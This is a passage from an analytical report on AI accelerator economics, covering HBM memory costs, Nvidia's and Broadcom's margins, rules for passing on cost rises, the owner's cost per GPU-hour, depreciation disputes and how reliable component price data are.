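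Multiplying a component's percentage price change by its share of production cost gives the percentage change in that cost. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of the average accelerator, so a 10% rise in HBM prices adds about 6%. The share has to be updated after a large price change. If HBM prices rose by 122% and nothing else changed, memory would make up 79% of the cost, and the next 10% rise would add about 8%.

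### The margin between cost and price

Epoch estimates that the B200 sells for $37,000. At a production cost of $6,400, Nvidia would keep $30,600, a gross margin of 83%. The margin would be 79% at a price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. Nvidia pays for research, chip design and software out of this margin, which is so high because buyers want more accelerators than Nvidia can supply.

Nvidia's reported company-wide gross margin is lower than 83%. It was 75.5% in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and 71.3% in the following year. The H20 charge accounts for about two points of that fall. The margin was 75% in the quarter to 26 April 2026, on revenue of $81.6 billion and gross profit of $61.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026), and 75% again in the quarter to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026).

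Much of the gap between the B200's 83% margin and Nvidia's 75% company margin comes from the other hardware Nvidia sells with its chips. Most Blackwell revenue comes from boards and trays that combine accelerators with other components, which Epoch AI thinks probably carry lower margins. If Nvidia sold each $37,000 B200 with $11,400 of processors, networking and other hardware at a 50% margin, the bundle would sell for $48,400 and cost Nvidia $12,100, giving a margin of 75%. This split is hypothetical, and Nvidia's other businesses also affect the company margin, but the example shows that both margins can be correct.

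A forecaster should therefore use the margin for the specific product. Applying Nvidia's 75% company-wide margin to a B200 that costs $6,400 would give a price of $25,600, well below every reported price.

### Google and Amazon pay a smaller margin

Google has long worked with Broadcom on TPUs, while Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with support from companies such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI's *Changelog* estimates Broadcom's gross margin at 50% to 65% for the years after 2023. At those margins, Google pays 2 to 2.9 times production cost, compared with the 5.8 times that a B200 buyer pays Nvidia.

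The table uses the purchase prices that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026.

| Accelerator | Estimated purchase price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

Google pays about a third as much as Nvidia's customers for the same 8-bit speed, and nearly all of the difference is margin, because the TPU v7 and the B200 have similar production costs per H100-equivalent. Subtracting Broadcom's 50% to 65% margin from the TPU v7's price leaves a production cost of $4,100 to $5,900, or about $1,800 to $2,500 per H100-equivalent. The B200's production cost of $6,400 works out to about $2,500 per H100-equivalent, and the updated figure of $5,000 to about $2,000.

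The comparison understates Google's costs somewhat, because Google also pays for its own chip designers and for the software that runs on TPUs, and the price includes neither. The figures are also estimates, since the arrangement is private. Epoch lowered its range for Broadcom's margin from 50–70% to 50–65%, which contributed to a 36% increase in its estimate of total TPU computing capacity.

### Two pass-through rules

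A forecaster who expects component costs to rise needs a rule for how much of the rise reaches the buyer. The simplest rules keep the designer's margin constant, either in dollars or as a percentage of the price.

With a constant dollar margin,

new price = old price + rise in production cost

With a constant percentage margin, the price rises in the same proportion as the cost:

new price = old price × (new production cost ÷ old production cost)

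If HBM prices rise by 50%, the memory in a B200 costs $1,440 more. With an 80% packaging yield, the increase per working unit is $1,800, which raises production cost by 28%, from $6,400 to $8,200. The table compares the two rules with the case in which the designer absorbs the whole increase.

| Rule | New price | Price rise | Dollar margin | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer absorbs the rise | $37,000 | 0% | $28,800 | 78% |
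| Constant dollar margin | $38,800 | 5% | $30,600 | 79% |
| Constant percentage margin | $47,400 | 28% | $39,200 | 83% |

The rules give prices $8,600 apart for the same cost increase. This gap exceeds the B200's production cost, so the choice of rule matters more than any uncertainty in the bill of materials. The gap is wide because Nvidia's margin is high. Keeping an 83% margin constant adds $5.80 to the price for each extra dollar of cost, while keeping AMD's company-wide margin of about 55% constant would add $2.20.

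A seller might keep its dollar margin constant and pass on the rise in memory cost as a surcharge, which is easier to defend to large customers who follow memory prices closely. A company whose investors watch its gross margin might keep its percentage margin constant instead. Under both rules the price depends on cost, but that may not hold in a shortage. If memory supply limits how many accelerators Nvidia can build, Nvidia can charge whatever buyers will pay for that number, and more expensive memory would mainly move profit from Nvidia to the memory makers.

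Past price changes between generations look closer to a constant percentage margin. Epoch puts the H200's bill of materials at $3,480 and the price of an H100 or H200 at $25,000. Moving to the B200 added about $2,900 to production cost and $12,000 to the price, so the price rose by $4.10 for each added dollar of cost. But buyers were also paying for the B200's computing power, which is more than twice the H200's. A 2027 rise in the price of an accelerator that is already on sale is a better test, because the buyer gets nothing extra.

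### Nvidia's reported price rise for 2027

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15% more in many cases for servers containing its chips. The increases apply to systems shipping in early 2027, including Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and vary with chip generation and amount of memory, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story. The companies that build the servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle had passed on the news. The price was leaked, Nvidia did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia users notified of over 15% AI-related price hikes* (2026).

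The report concerns servers, so the fairest comparison is with the $48,400 bundle from the margin example. The table applies both rules to the B200 alone and to the bundle, using two HBM forecasts from August and TrendForce's November forecast.

| Rise in HBM price | Added cost per B200 | B200 price, constant dollar margin | B200 price, constant percentage margin | Bundle price, constant dollar margin | Bundle price, constant percentage margin |
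|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (analysts, August) | $1,800 | +5% | +28% | +4% | +15% |
| 79% (UBS, August) | $2,840 | +8% | +44% | +6% | +24% |
| 122% (TrendForce, November) | $4,390 | +12% | +69% | +9% | +36% |

A 15% price increase is more than Nvidia would need to keep its dollar margin constant if only HBM costs rose, even under the highest forecast. It keeps the percentage margin on the bundle constant only if HBM prices rise by about 50%. If they rise by more, the percentage margin shrinks, even though the increase more than covers the extra HBM cost.

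The size of the bundle is an assumption, so a Rubin rack provides a second estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that such systems cost several million dollars and that a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators contains more than 20 terabytes of HBM. If a rack sells for $3 million to $4 million, a 15% rise adds $450,000 to $600,000. The UBS and TrendForce forecasts would add about $255,000 and $390,000 to the cost of its HBM. The buyer would pay between $1.20 and $2.40 more for each extra dollar of HBM cost.

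Even that range is probably too high for HBM pass-through. The rack's processors have their own memory, and ordinary memory has also become much more expensive, so some of the 15% must cover that increase. However, the report described increases of more than 15%, which would raise the estimate. A working assumption for 2027 is that each extra dollar of memory cost of any kind adds between one and two dollars to the price. This is much closer to a constant dollar margin, which would add one dollar, than to a constant percentage margin on a B200, which would add $5.80.

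Fubon Research, a Taiwanese broker's research arm, takes a more favourable view of Nvidia's position. According to TrendForce, it estimates that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75% to 80% by raising system prices, even if the HBM4 in a Rubin system cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. This assumes that customers would accept the higher prices, and the 15% figure is the only evidence of what Nvidia has asked for.

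Bundle prices could rise further, because customers heard about the 15% increase in August, before memory makers and buyers finished their 2027 contract talks in October. By then, the expected HBM price had risen. If HBM prices rose by 122% and bundle prices by only 15%, the margin on the example bundle would drop from 75% to about 70%. Nvidia's quarterly accounts in 2027 will therefore show fairly clearly which rule was closer. A margin that stays near 75% would mean that Nvidia had raised prices again or paid less for memory than forecast.

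### Sharing the increase at AMD

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on 3 November 2026 that the company had long-term agreements with some suppliers and customers and was working with customers to share the higher cost of memory and other components, according to 이 of Newspim. If AMD splits the increase with customers, each extra dollar of cost adds less than a dollar to the price, and AMD's dollar margin per accelerator falls. Both pass-through rules would then overstate AMD's prices.

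AMD's forecasts fit that reading, but only loosely. It forecast a gross margin of 55% for the fourth quarter, down from 56%. The margin covers the whole company, and AMD expected its AI accelerators to bring in more revenue than its server processors for the first time that quarter. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* says AMD's AI chips carry slightly lower margins for now and that launching new products adds costs. A shift towards AI chips could explain the one-point fall without any sharing.

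AMD has more reason than Nvidia to pass on higher costs, because its margin is lower. If a company with a 55% margin absorbs a 20% rise in its costs, its margin falls by nine points, compared with about three and a half points for a company with an 83% margin. But AMD has less power to raise prices, because it is competing for customers who already use Nvidia's chips.

Buyers of in-house chips are more exposed to memory prices than Nvidia's customers are. If memory makes up 63% of the TPU v7's production cost of about $5,000, a 50% rise in HBM prices adds roughly $1,600. Even if Broadcom passes on the increase without adding margin, Google's price rises by 13%, compared with 5% for a B200 under the same assumption. The TPU would still cost Google far less per unit of computing than a B200 costs Nvidia's customers, but a forecast of Google's computing costs should give memory prices more weight.

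## What an hour of compute costs its owner

A company that buys a B200 for $37,000 has to recover that sum, plus the cost of the servers, network and building around it, over the hours the accelerator does useful work. The owner's cost per GPU-hour is the rent that would exactly cover these costs.

### The formula

owner's cost per GPU-hour = (annualised capital cost + yearly running costs) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

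*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines the cost of an hour of compute as the total cost of ownership divided by the GPU-hours delivered to workloads. The total includes running costs such as electricity, cooling, maintenance and staff. Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which somebody uses the accelerator.

Annualised capital cost is the purchase price multiplied by a capital recovery factor:

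capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years the equipment stays in use. The factor is the equal yearly payment that would repay a one-dollar loan with interest over n years. r should also cover the return shareholders expect on their money.

For five years at 10%, the factor is 0.264. An owner who spends $50,000 per accelerator therefore has to recover $13,190 a year, or $1.51 an hour if the accelerator runs constantly, before paying for power. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) leaves out interest and divides the purchase price by the hours of use, which would give only $1.14 an hour. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks, equivalent to five years at about 6.5%, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

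### From chip to cluster

Host processors prepare data for the accelerators and run the operating system. Switches, network cards and cables let thousands of accelerators work on one job, and storage holds the training data and the models. The building needs transformers, batteries, backup generators and cooling.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com news report, gives a breakdown by the broker Bernstein, which put the cost of a data centre at about $5.9 million per GB200 NVL72 rack, or $82,000 for each of the rack's 72 accelerators.

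| Item | Share of capital cost | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39% | $32,000 |
| Networking | 13% | $10,700 |
| Host processors | 3% | $2,500 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | about $1,000 |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | nearly a third | about $27,000 |
| Everything else | about a tenth | about $9,000 |

An accelerator with its share of servers, network and storage costs about $47,000, which can reasonably be rounded to $50,000. The building and its power and cooling systems add about $35,000.

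Analysts disagree about how much of a data centre's capital cost goes on computing equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of about 80% and puts Epoch's figure at around 70%. Bernstein's is 58%. Estimates of the total also vary. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, while Bernstein gives $35 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put it at $50 billion in October 2026. His figure includes land and power, and by then customers were preparing for the more expensive Rubin generation.

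### A worked example

The example below adds the cost of the building and the running costs to the $50,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), puts next-generation AI data centres at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, excluding the computing equipment. At the lower end, 2 kilowatts of capacity costs $30,000, which the example spreads over 15 years.

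The example uses Epoch's average electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its estimate that cooling and other losses add 14% to consumption. Epoch's figures for other running costs, such as maintenance, staff, taxes and land, come to about $300 a year per kilowatt. The example also uses an interest rate of 10% and utilisation of 70%.

| Cost | Per accelerator per year | Per hour used |
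|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, server, network and storage | $13,190 | $2.15 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $3,940 | $0.64 |
| Electricity | $1,170 | $0.19 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and land | $600 | $0.10 |
| Total | $18,900 | $3.08 |

Two other models give similar results. Epoch's total of $8.5 million a year per megawatt works out to $17,000 a year for a 2-kilowatt accelerator, and most of the difference from the estimate above comes from Epoch's lower interest rate. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI, uses a $285,000 server with eight accelerators, adds 18% for network and storage, and assumes rented data-centre space. With 9.33% interest over five years and 70% utilisation, its estimate is $2.40 per accelerator for each busy hour, excluding electricity. Its server costs less per accelerator than the one above and draws only about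 1.3 kilowatts for each.

Electricity accounts for 6% of the total hourly cost. Doubling its price would add 19 cents an hour, less than a fall in utilisation from 70% to 65% would add.

### Lifetime, utilisation and interest

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Range | Cost per hour used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% to 95% | $4.24 to $2.32 | $1.92 |
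| Useful life of computing equipment | 3 to 7 years | $4.21 to $2.61 | $1.60 |
| Interest rate | 15% to 5% | $3.56 to $2.64 | $0.91 |

Utilisation has the largest effect on the hourly cost because an idle accelerator also leaves its share of the building idle. For the computing equipment alone, useful life has a larger effect than utilisation, $1.60 an hour against $1.43. Shortening useful life from five years to three adds $1.13 an hour, while extending it from five to seven saves only $0.48, because each added year lowers the hourly cost by less than the one before.

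A cloud company can count every rented hour towards utilisation, because it earns money even while a customer's program is waiting for data. A company that runs its own accelerators should count only the hours in which they do useful work. Public research centres with long queues of jobs can achieve high utilisation. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay keeps its accelerators busy 85% to 94% of the time. Commercial owners also lose time at the start. According to Huang, four to five months typically pass between the equipment arriving and producing useful output, which is 7% to 8% of a five-year life.

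Interest rates differ widely between owners. The largest technology companies can pay for data centres from their own cash flow, but the yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, approached 15% in October 2026. That yield, reached during a sell-off, probably overstates the company's average cost of capital, but applying Epoch's rate to such a company would still underestimate its break-even rent.

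Changes in hardware prices have a modest effect by comparison. Each extra $1,000 of capital per accelerator adds 4.3 cents to the cost of an hour. The 122% rise in HBM prices that TrendForce forecasts would add $4,390 to the production cost of a B200. If Nvidia passed that increase on dollar for dollar, the owner's cost would rise by 19 cents an hour.

### The dispute over useful life

Accelerators rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a US academic cluster that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates are based on six failed cards, but they are far below the often-quoted 9% a year, which counts interruptions to jobs. Google Cloud kept the P100 available for nine years, and Microsoft Azure kept the V100 available for eight.

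In company accounts, management estimates how long an asset will be useful. Amazon raised its estimate for servers from three years to four in 2020, and theCUBE Research reports that the three largest cloud companies all later moved to six. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon cut the estimate for some of its servers back to five years in 2025, citing the faster pace of technology. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years that same year, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

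The investor Michael Burry thinks these lives are too long. He argues that Nvidia's 12-to-18-month product cycle makes each generation obsolete well before it is fully depreciated, and estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, he compares the AI buildout to companies that leased out IBM mainframes in the 1960s and depreciated them over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM released its next model, and the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80% by 1970.

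Second-hand prices seem to support Burry. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building clusters from discarded hardware, found A100s on eBay for $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below the original price, and V100s for $60.

Rents suggest the opposite. Zeoli puts the A100's market rent six years after launch at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, and its power and space at about $0.40. H100 rents rose during 2026, and SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028. Nvidia expects supply to remain tight until the end of its 2028 financial year (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

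The two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. At 70% utilisation, even the lowest of those rents would earn an A100's owner about $3,800 a year after running costs, so a $1,900 card would pay for itself in six months. The gap is probably because an eBay buyer gets only the card, without a server, a fast network or customers. For an owner who already has those things, rent is better evidence of an old accelerator's value, but it is also more likely to change suddenly. Burry attributes the recovery in rents to shortages of memory and power, which would end when supply caught up, and an owner with idle accelerators has reason to accept any rent above running costs.

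### Why the calculation is partly circular

An owner should retire an accelerator when its rent no longer covers the cost of keeping it. If rent starts at R and falls by a share g each year, and keeping the accelerator costs c an hour, that happens after

useful life = ln(R ÷ c) ÷ −ln(1 − g)

The table starts from a rent of $3. The second column uses Zeoli's running cost of $0.40. The third uses $1.00, assuming that power is scarce and the old accelerator occupies a place where a new one could earn more.

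| Yearly fall in rent | Useful life if keeping it costs $0.40 an hour | Useful life if keeping it costs $1.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| 30% | 5.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 40% | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the hardware and disagree only about g. Zeoli calculates an 18% yearly fall for the A100, but this may exaggerate the drop because it starts from Amazon's list price. But g is itself a forecast of the price of compute, and the forecaster needed the useful life to make that forecast.

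The same problem affects some of the published evidence. In September 2026 Nvidia showed investors a chart, based on data from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, in which old accelerators kept much of their value. Burry says the values were calculated from projected rents over an assumed eight-year life. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that accelerators last eight years. Huang was running Nvidia when he put its chips' likely life at eight years or more, and Burry holds options that pay off if Nvidia's shares fall.

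A forecaster can't remove the circularity but can state the assumption openly. The capital recovery factor treats an hour in year five as worth as much as an hour in year one. If rents fall by g a year, the first year has to bring in

first-year capital cost = price × (r + g) ÷ (1 − ((1 − g) ÷ (1 + r))ⁿ)

If hourly earnings fall 18% a year, the $50,000 of equipment has to earn $2.08 an hour in its first year and $0.94 in its fifth at full use, compared with a constant $1.51. Earnings on the H100 have been even more uneven. Zeoli estimates that one bought in late 2023 will earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of that in the first two years. A constant hourly cost therefore makes new accelerators look more profitable than they are and old ones less profitable than they are.

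In the long run, the cost of buying the same computing power new determines g. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) calls this cost replacement value. Higher component prices make new computing power more expensive, so they raise the cost of an owner's next accelerator and keep the old ones worth running for longer.

### What gets cheaper as chips improve

A GPU-hour can cost more on a better chip. Lee and Greenbaum assume that a Rubin accelerator costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and needs 3 kilowatts of power. Under the assumptions of the worked example, an hour on it would cost $4.86, 58% more than the $3.08 above. Computing would become cheaper only if Rubin did more than 1.58 times as much work in that hour.

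Better chips reduce the parts of the hourly cost at different rates. The $2.15 for computing equipment falls as computing power per dollar rises. The $0.64 for the building and $0.19 for electricity fall as computing power per watt rises, because an owner buys both by the kilowatt. If a new generation of chips doubled computing power per dollar but used as much energy per operation as the old one, the cost of a fixed amount of work would drop from $3.08 to $2.01, a fall of 35%. If it also did 50% more work per watt, the cost would be $1.70, a fall of 45%.

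The property firm JLL expects the average cost of building a data centre to rise 6% in 2026, to $11.3 million per megawatt, according to Quartz (2026). Lee and Greenbaum warn that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of accelerators. If rapid chip progress cut the life of the building in the example from 15 years to seven, an hour of compute would cost 36 cents more.

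The costs of networks, host processors and storage do not fall with accelerator prices either. Accelerators make up about two-thirds of the cost of computing equipment in Bernstein's breakdown, and so slightly less than half of the $3.08. Bernstein estimated that switching from Nvidia's accelerators to custom chips, whose makers take smaller margins, would cut the total capital cost of a data centre by only about 19%.

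## Price data for components: filings, contracts, spot markets and leaks

Accelerator designers keep their component costs private, so anyone estimating production cost works from prices that others have surveyed, calculated, quoted or leaked. A component can have several such prices at once. In August 2026, a 36 GB stack of HBM3E reportedly cost $2,100 on the spot market and less than $520 under contract. The average export price for the customs category that includes it was $22.90.

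Six questions help to decide what a price is good for:

- Did a buyer pay it, or is it an asking price or a forecast?
- How much volume did it cover?
- When did it apply?
- Which product was it for, down to the generation, the capacity and the unit of sale?
- Who reported it, and what would they gain if others believed it?
- Can anyone check it against independent figures?

In February 2026, Samsung was reportedly asking about $700 for an HBM4 stack, but no buyer had paid that price and the volume was unknown. 聯合新聞網's *三星HBM4報價 比前一代漲30％*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that Samsung's shares closed 4.9% higher, at a record, on the day's news, so Samsung stood to gain from the story. TrendForce later estimated the price at $590 or more, so the asking price may have been up to 19% too high.

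### Company accounts

Company accounts record actual sales and purchases and cover everything a company sold, and auditors check the annual figures. But the accounts give totals, and calculating a price also requires a quantity. For example, TSMC discloses N3's share of its wafer revenue but not how many N3 wafers it shipped.

Nvidia's inventory has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held inventory with a production cost of $21.4 billion in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch attributes 70% to 80% of both totals to accelerators, which puts finished accelerators at about $6.6 billion. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. The finished accelerators could include that many H200s only if each cost less than about $9,400 to make. Epoch estimates $3,480, so this comparison rules out only a very large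 error in its estimate. The H20 write-down was more informative because most of it concerned one product.

Revenue figures put a tighter limit on HBM prices. Epoch estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing a maker's HBM revenue by its market share, and its quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to $35.1 billion. At the prices Epoch assumes, the four big accelerator designers used $31.5 billion of HBM that year. If Epoch's quantities are right, the average price was at most about 11% higher than it assumes, because otherwise the four designers would have bought more HBM than the whole industry sold. This limit depends on market-share estimates. Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market does not independently confirm Epoch's total, because Epoch checked its quarterly figures against it.

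Some disclosures show where spending is heading but not what components cost. Nvidia's long-term purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and the company said the latest commitments were mainly for memory. Without the number of gigabytes, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from higher prices.

Executives' statements on earnings calls are also on the record, but they tend to describe contracts without giving prices. TechSpot reports that Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, told analysts that Samsung's long-term contracts would run for at least five years and include floor prices. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix denied speculation in Korean media that it was selling HBM3E cheaply under old contracts, but would not disclose the terms.

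Company accounts are also slow to reflect price changes. Epoch assumes that an accelerator reaches its buyer about ten weeks after TSMC completes the logic wafer and eight weeks after packaging begins. A change in the wafer price on 1 January would therefore affect the production cost of accelerators sold from mid-March, and the quarterly results covering those sales would appear weeks later.

### Backing out a wafer price from revenue

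Dividing revenue by volume gives the average price of a wafer:

average wafer price = revenue from the node ÷ wafers shipped

The table applies this to N3 in 2025. Its last column divides revenue, taken from TSMC's disclosures, by SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates.

| Quarter of 2025 | N3 revenue | Epoch AI's wafer count | SemiAnalysis's wafer count | Average price from SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
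| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch's wafer counts cannot be used to find the price per wafer, because Epoch calculated them by dividing revenue by an assumed price of $20,000. Dividing revenue by those counts returns $20,000 in every quarter. Checking the price requires a wafer count made without assuming a price, such as an estimate from factory capacity. SemiAnalysis's counts may also assume a price.

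Epoch's wafer counts are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch suggests this may be because it uses a fixed price per wafer, while the average price changes with the mix of N3 variants and customers. If the true average is 10% above the fixed price, the wafer count comes out 10% too high.

The bias gets worse when prices are rising. If TSMC charged 7.5% more for N3 wafers in 2027 and shipped 20% more of them, its N3 revenue would grow by 29%. An analyst who still divided that revenue by $20,000 per wafer would conclude that shipments grew by 29% and the price stayed the same. Dividing by a fixed price counts every price rise as extra volume, so the resulting series can never show the price changes a forecaster is looking for.

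When the price can vary, SemiAnalysis's counts imply that the average N3 price fell by 8% between the first and last quarters of 2025, although TechInsights says TSMC raises prices every year. A changing mix of customers or errors in the counts would explain the fall better than a price cut. The revenue figure is also slightly uncertain because TSMC rounds each node's share to a whole percentage. For the fourth quarter, when the share was 28%, rounding could move the implied price by about $370 either way.

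The annual average of about $21,600 is more reliable than any single quarter's figure, but it covers all of TSMC's N3 customers. If the four big accelerator designers, with about 12% of advanced logic production, paid 10% more than everyone else, the average would rise by 1.2%, far too little for this method to detect.

### Surveyed contract prices

TrendForce collects contract prices from the memory trade and publishes averages for named products. Its DRAMeXchange service put the average contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs at $25 in August 2026, up from $24 in July. Each average is for a specific product, month and type of deal, and the method stays the same from month to month, so a change in the average probably reflects a change in the market.

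The priced product still has to match the one in the forecast. That DDR4 chip costs about $3.13 per gigabit, roughly twice the $1.50 reported for HBM3E. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM sells for close to the same price as conventional DRAM. A forecaster who treated the DDR4 price as typical of all DRAM would greatly overestimate what memory makers earn from DDR5.

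TrendForce also runs a news service that summarises press reports and, by its own account, operates independently of its research team. A figure attributed to TrendForce may therefore come from its own survey or from a press report. In December 2025, for example, *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) relayed a Korean report of a nearly 20% rise, while TrendForce's researchers expected only a slight one that month.

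A survey of current contracts is also much more reliable than a forecast of the next ones, even from the same firm. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* (2025) came out in September 2025 with "HBM3e Price Drop" in its title, but the firm had reversed that forecast by December. Because HBM contracts are annual, a survey can show a stable price for months after market conditions have changed. The 2027 talks were still unsettled in mid-August 2026, so every 2027 HBM price published by then was an asking price or a forecast.

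### Two prices for one HBM3E stack

At the end of August 2026, the Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily reported that a 36 GB HBM3E stack cost $2,100 on the spot market. The fullest English account, TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026), compares this with the long-term contract price but doesn't name the source of the figures. 聯合新聞網's *高頻寬記憶體現貨價飆漲* and 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026) attribute the figures to MegaGrid Supply, a memory market research firm, and give the contract price as 500,000 to 700,000 won.

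At the exchange rate in those reports, the contract price is about $370 to $510 per stack, or $1.27 to $1.78 per gigabit. That range includes the roughly $430 per stack, or $1.50 per gigabit, reported for Samsung's HBM3E, so the contract price is fairly credible. The spot price of $7.29 per gigabit comes from one firm, and none of the accounts gives the number of stacks sold at that price. MegaGrid also quoted $3,500 for a 16-layer HBM4 stack that makers were still preparing for mass production. That figure is more likely to be an offer than a price many buyers had paid.

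Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon buy most of their HBM under contract, so a forecast of their production cost should use the contract price. A B300 has eight 36 GB stacks, which together cost $2,900 to $4,100 under contract and $16,800 on the spot market. Using the spot price would add about $13,000 to the estimated cost of one accelerator, more than twice the bill of materials of a B200. The spot price is appropriate for a small designer without a supply agreement, or for a large one that needs extra stacks immediately.

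Spot prices are also a rough guide to future contract prices. A buyer's willingness to pay four or five times the contract price is strong evidence of a shortage, and makers can use such offers in negotiations. In 2026, spot prices correctly indicated that contract prices would rise but were a poor guide to how much. The 2027 HBM4 contracts, at a reported $3 to $5 per gigabit, were far above the old contract price but well below the August spot price of the older HBM3E.

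Long-term contracts make spot prices more extreme. Analysts cited by TrendForce expect these contracts to cover nearly half of the world's DRAM capacity by 2027. If supply is 2% short of demand and contract customers, who account for half of demand, receive everything they ordered, the other buyers are 4% short. If contract customers account for 70% of demand, the others are almost 7% short. The effect is weaker in practice because even Samsung's contract customers reportedly don't receive their full volumes, but a shift towards contracts can still raise the spot price sharply, as can a worse shortage.

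The price ranges in long-term contracts may also link spot and contract prices directly. In March 2026, according to TrendForce, Korean media described a likely design in which the contract price adjusts when the spot price leaves the agreed range. A forecaster who knew the range could work out how much of a spot rise would reach designers, but the companies keep the range private.

The Seoul Economic Daily figures changed as other writers repeated them. IntuitionLabs gives the same $2,100 spot price but a contract price of $300 to $400. It still describes the spot price as four to five times higher, although $2,100 is five to seven times those contract prices. It also dates the spot price to 4 September, which makes an August figure look new.

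### Korea's average export price

The same Korean newspaper report contained another price, an average of $22.90 per unit for exports in July 2026 of the DRAM used in AI chips. It comes from the Korea International Trade Association, whose figures cover all of Korea's exports. Customs data are therefore strong on volume and date, and exporters have little reason to use them to influence the market. They are weak on product, because the average is a unit value:

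unit value = total export value ÷ number of units

According to TrendForce, the category includes HBM and LPDDR, a low-power memory that costs far less per chip. Korea exported 592 million units in July, worth $13.55 billion, or an average of $22.90 each. The Chinese account gives the same number of units and the same average, but its total of $12.29 billion doesn't match them.

*HBM 수출단가 두달새 31%↑… 8월 반도체 수출 '역대 최대'* (송, 2026) reports a higher average price, $76.13 per unit, for the narrower category of "HBM-related" exports in July. Even this category can't consist mainly of HBM stacks. It had 132 million units that month, which as stacks would be enough for 16 million accelerators with eight stacks each. Nvidia shipped at most about 5 million Blackwell accelerators in all of 2025. The July exports were also worth $10.1 billion, almost as much as Epoch's estimate of worldwide HBM sales for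 the last quarter of 2025.

Neither average is therefore a contract price or a spot price, and neither is much better as a measure of price changes, because it also moves when the mix of products changes. Suppose the broader category contained only HBM stacks at $450 and other chips at $12. If stacks rose from 1.1% of units to 2.5%, the average would rise from $16.76 to $22.90 with no change in either price, which would account for the whole 37% increase Korea recorded between May and July. The actual increase probably reflects changes in both mix and prices, since makers were shipping more of the expensive HBM4 while ordinary DRAM prices were also rising.

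The Bank of Korea's export price index is a better guide to the direction of prices because it is designed to compare similar products over time. SBS Star's *Semiconductor Demand Drives Export Prices Up for 11th Consecutive Month* (2026) reports a 7.6% rise in DRAM prices for May 2026. The index doesn't give a dollar price per gigabyte, and Financial News' *Semiconductors Defy the Falling Won* (2026) cites the won-denominated version, which also changes with the exchange rate. In July, the dollar fell against the won, which hid part of the rise in chip prices.

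### Analyst models and teardowns

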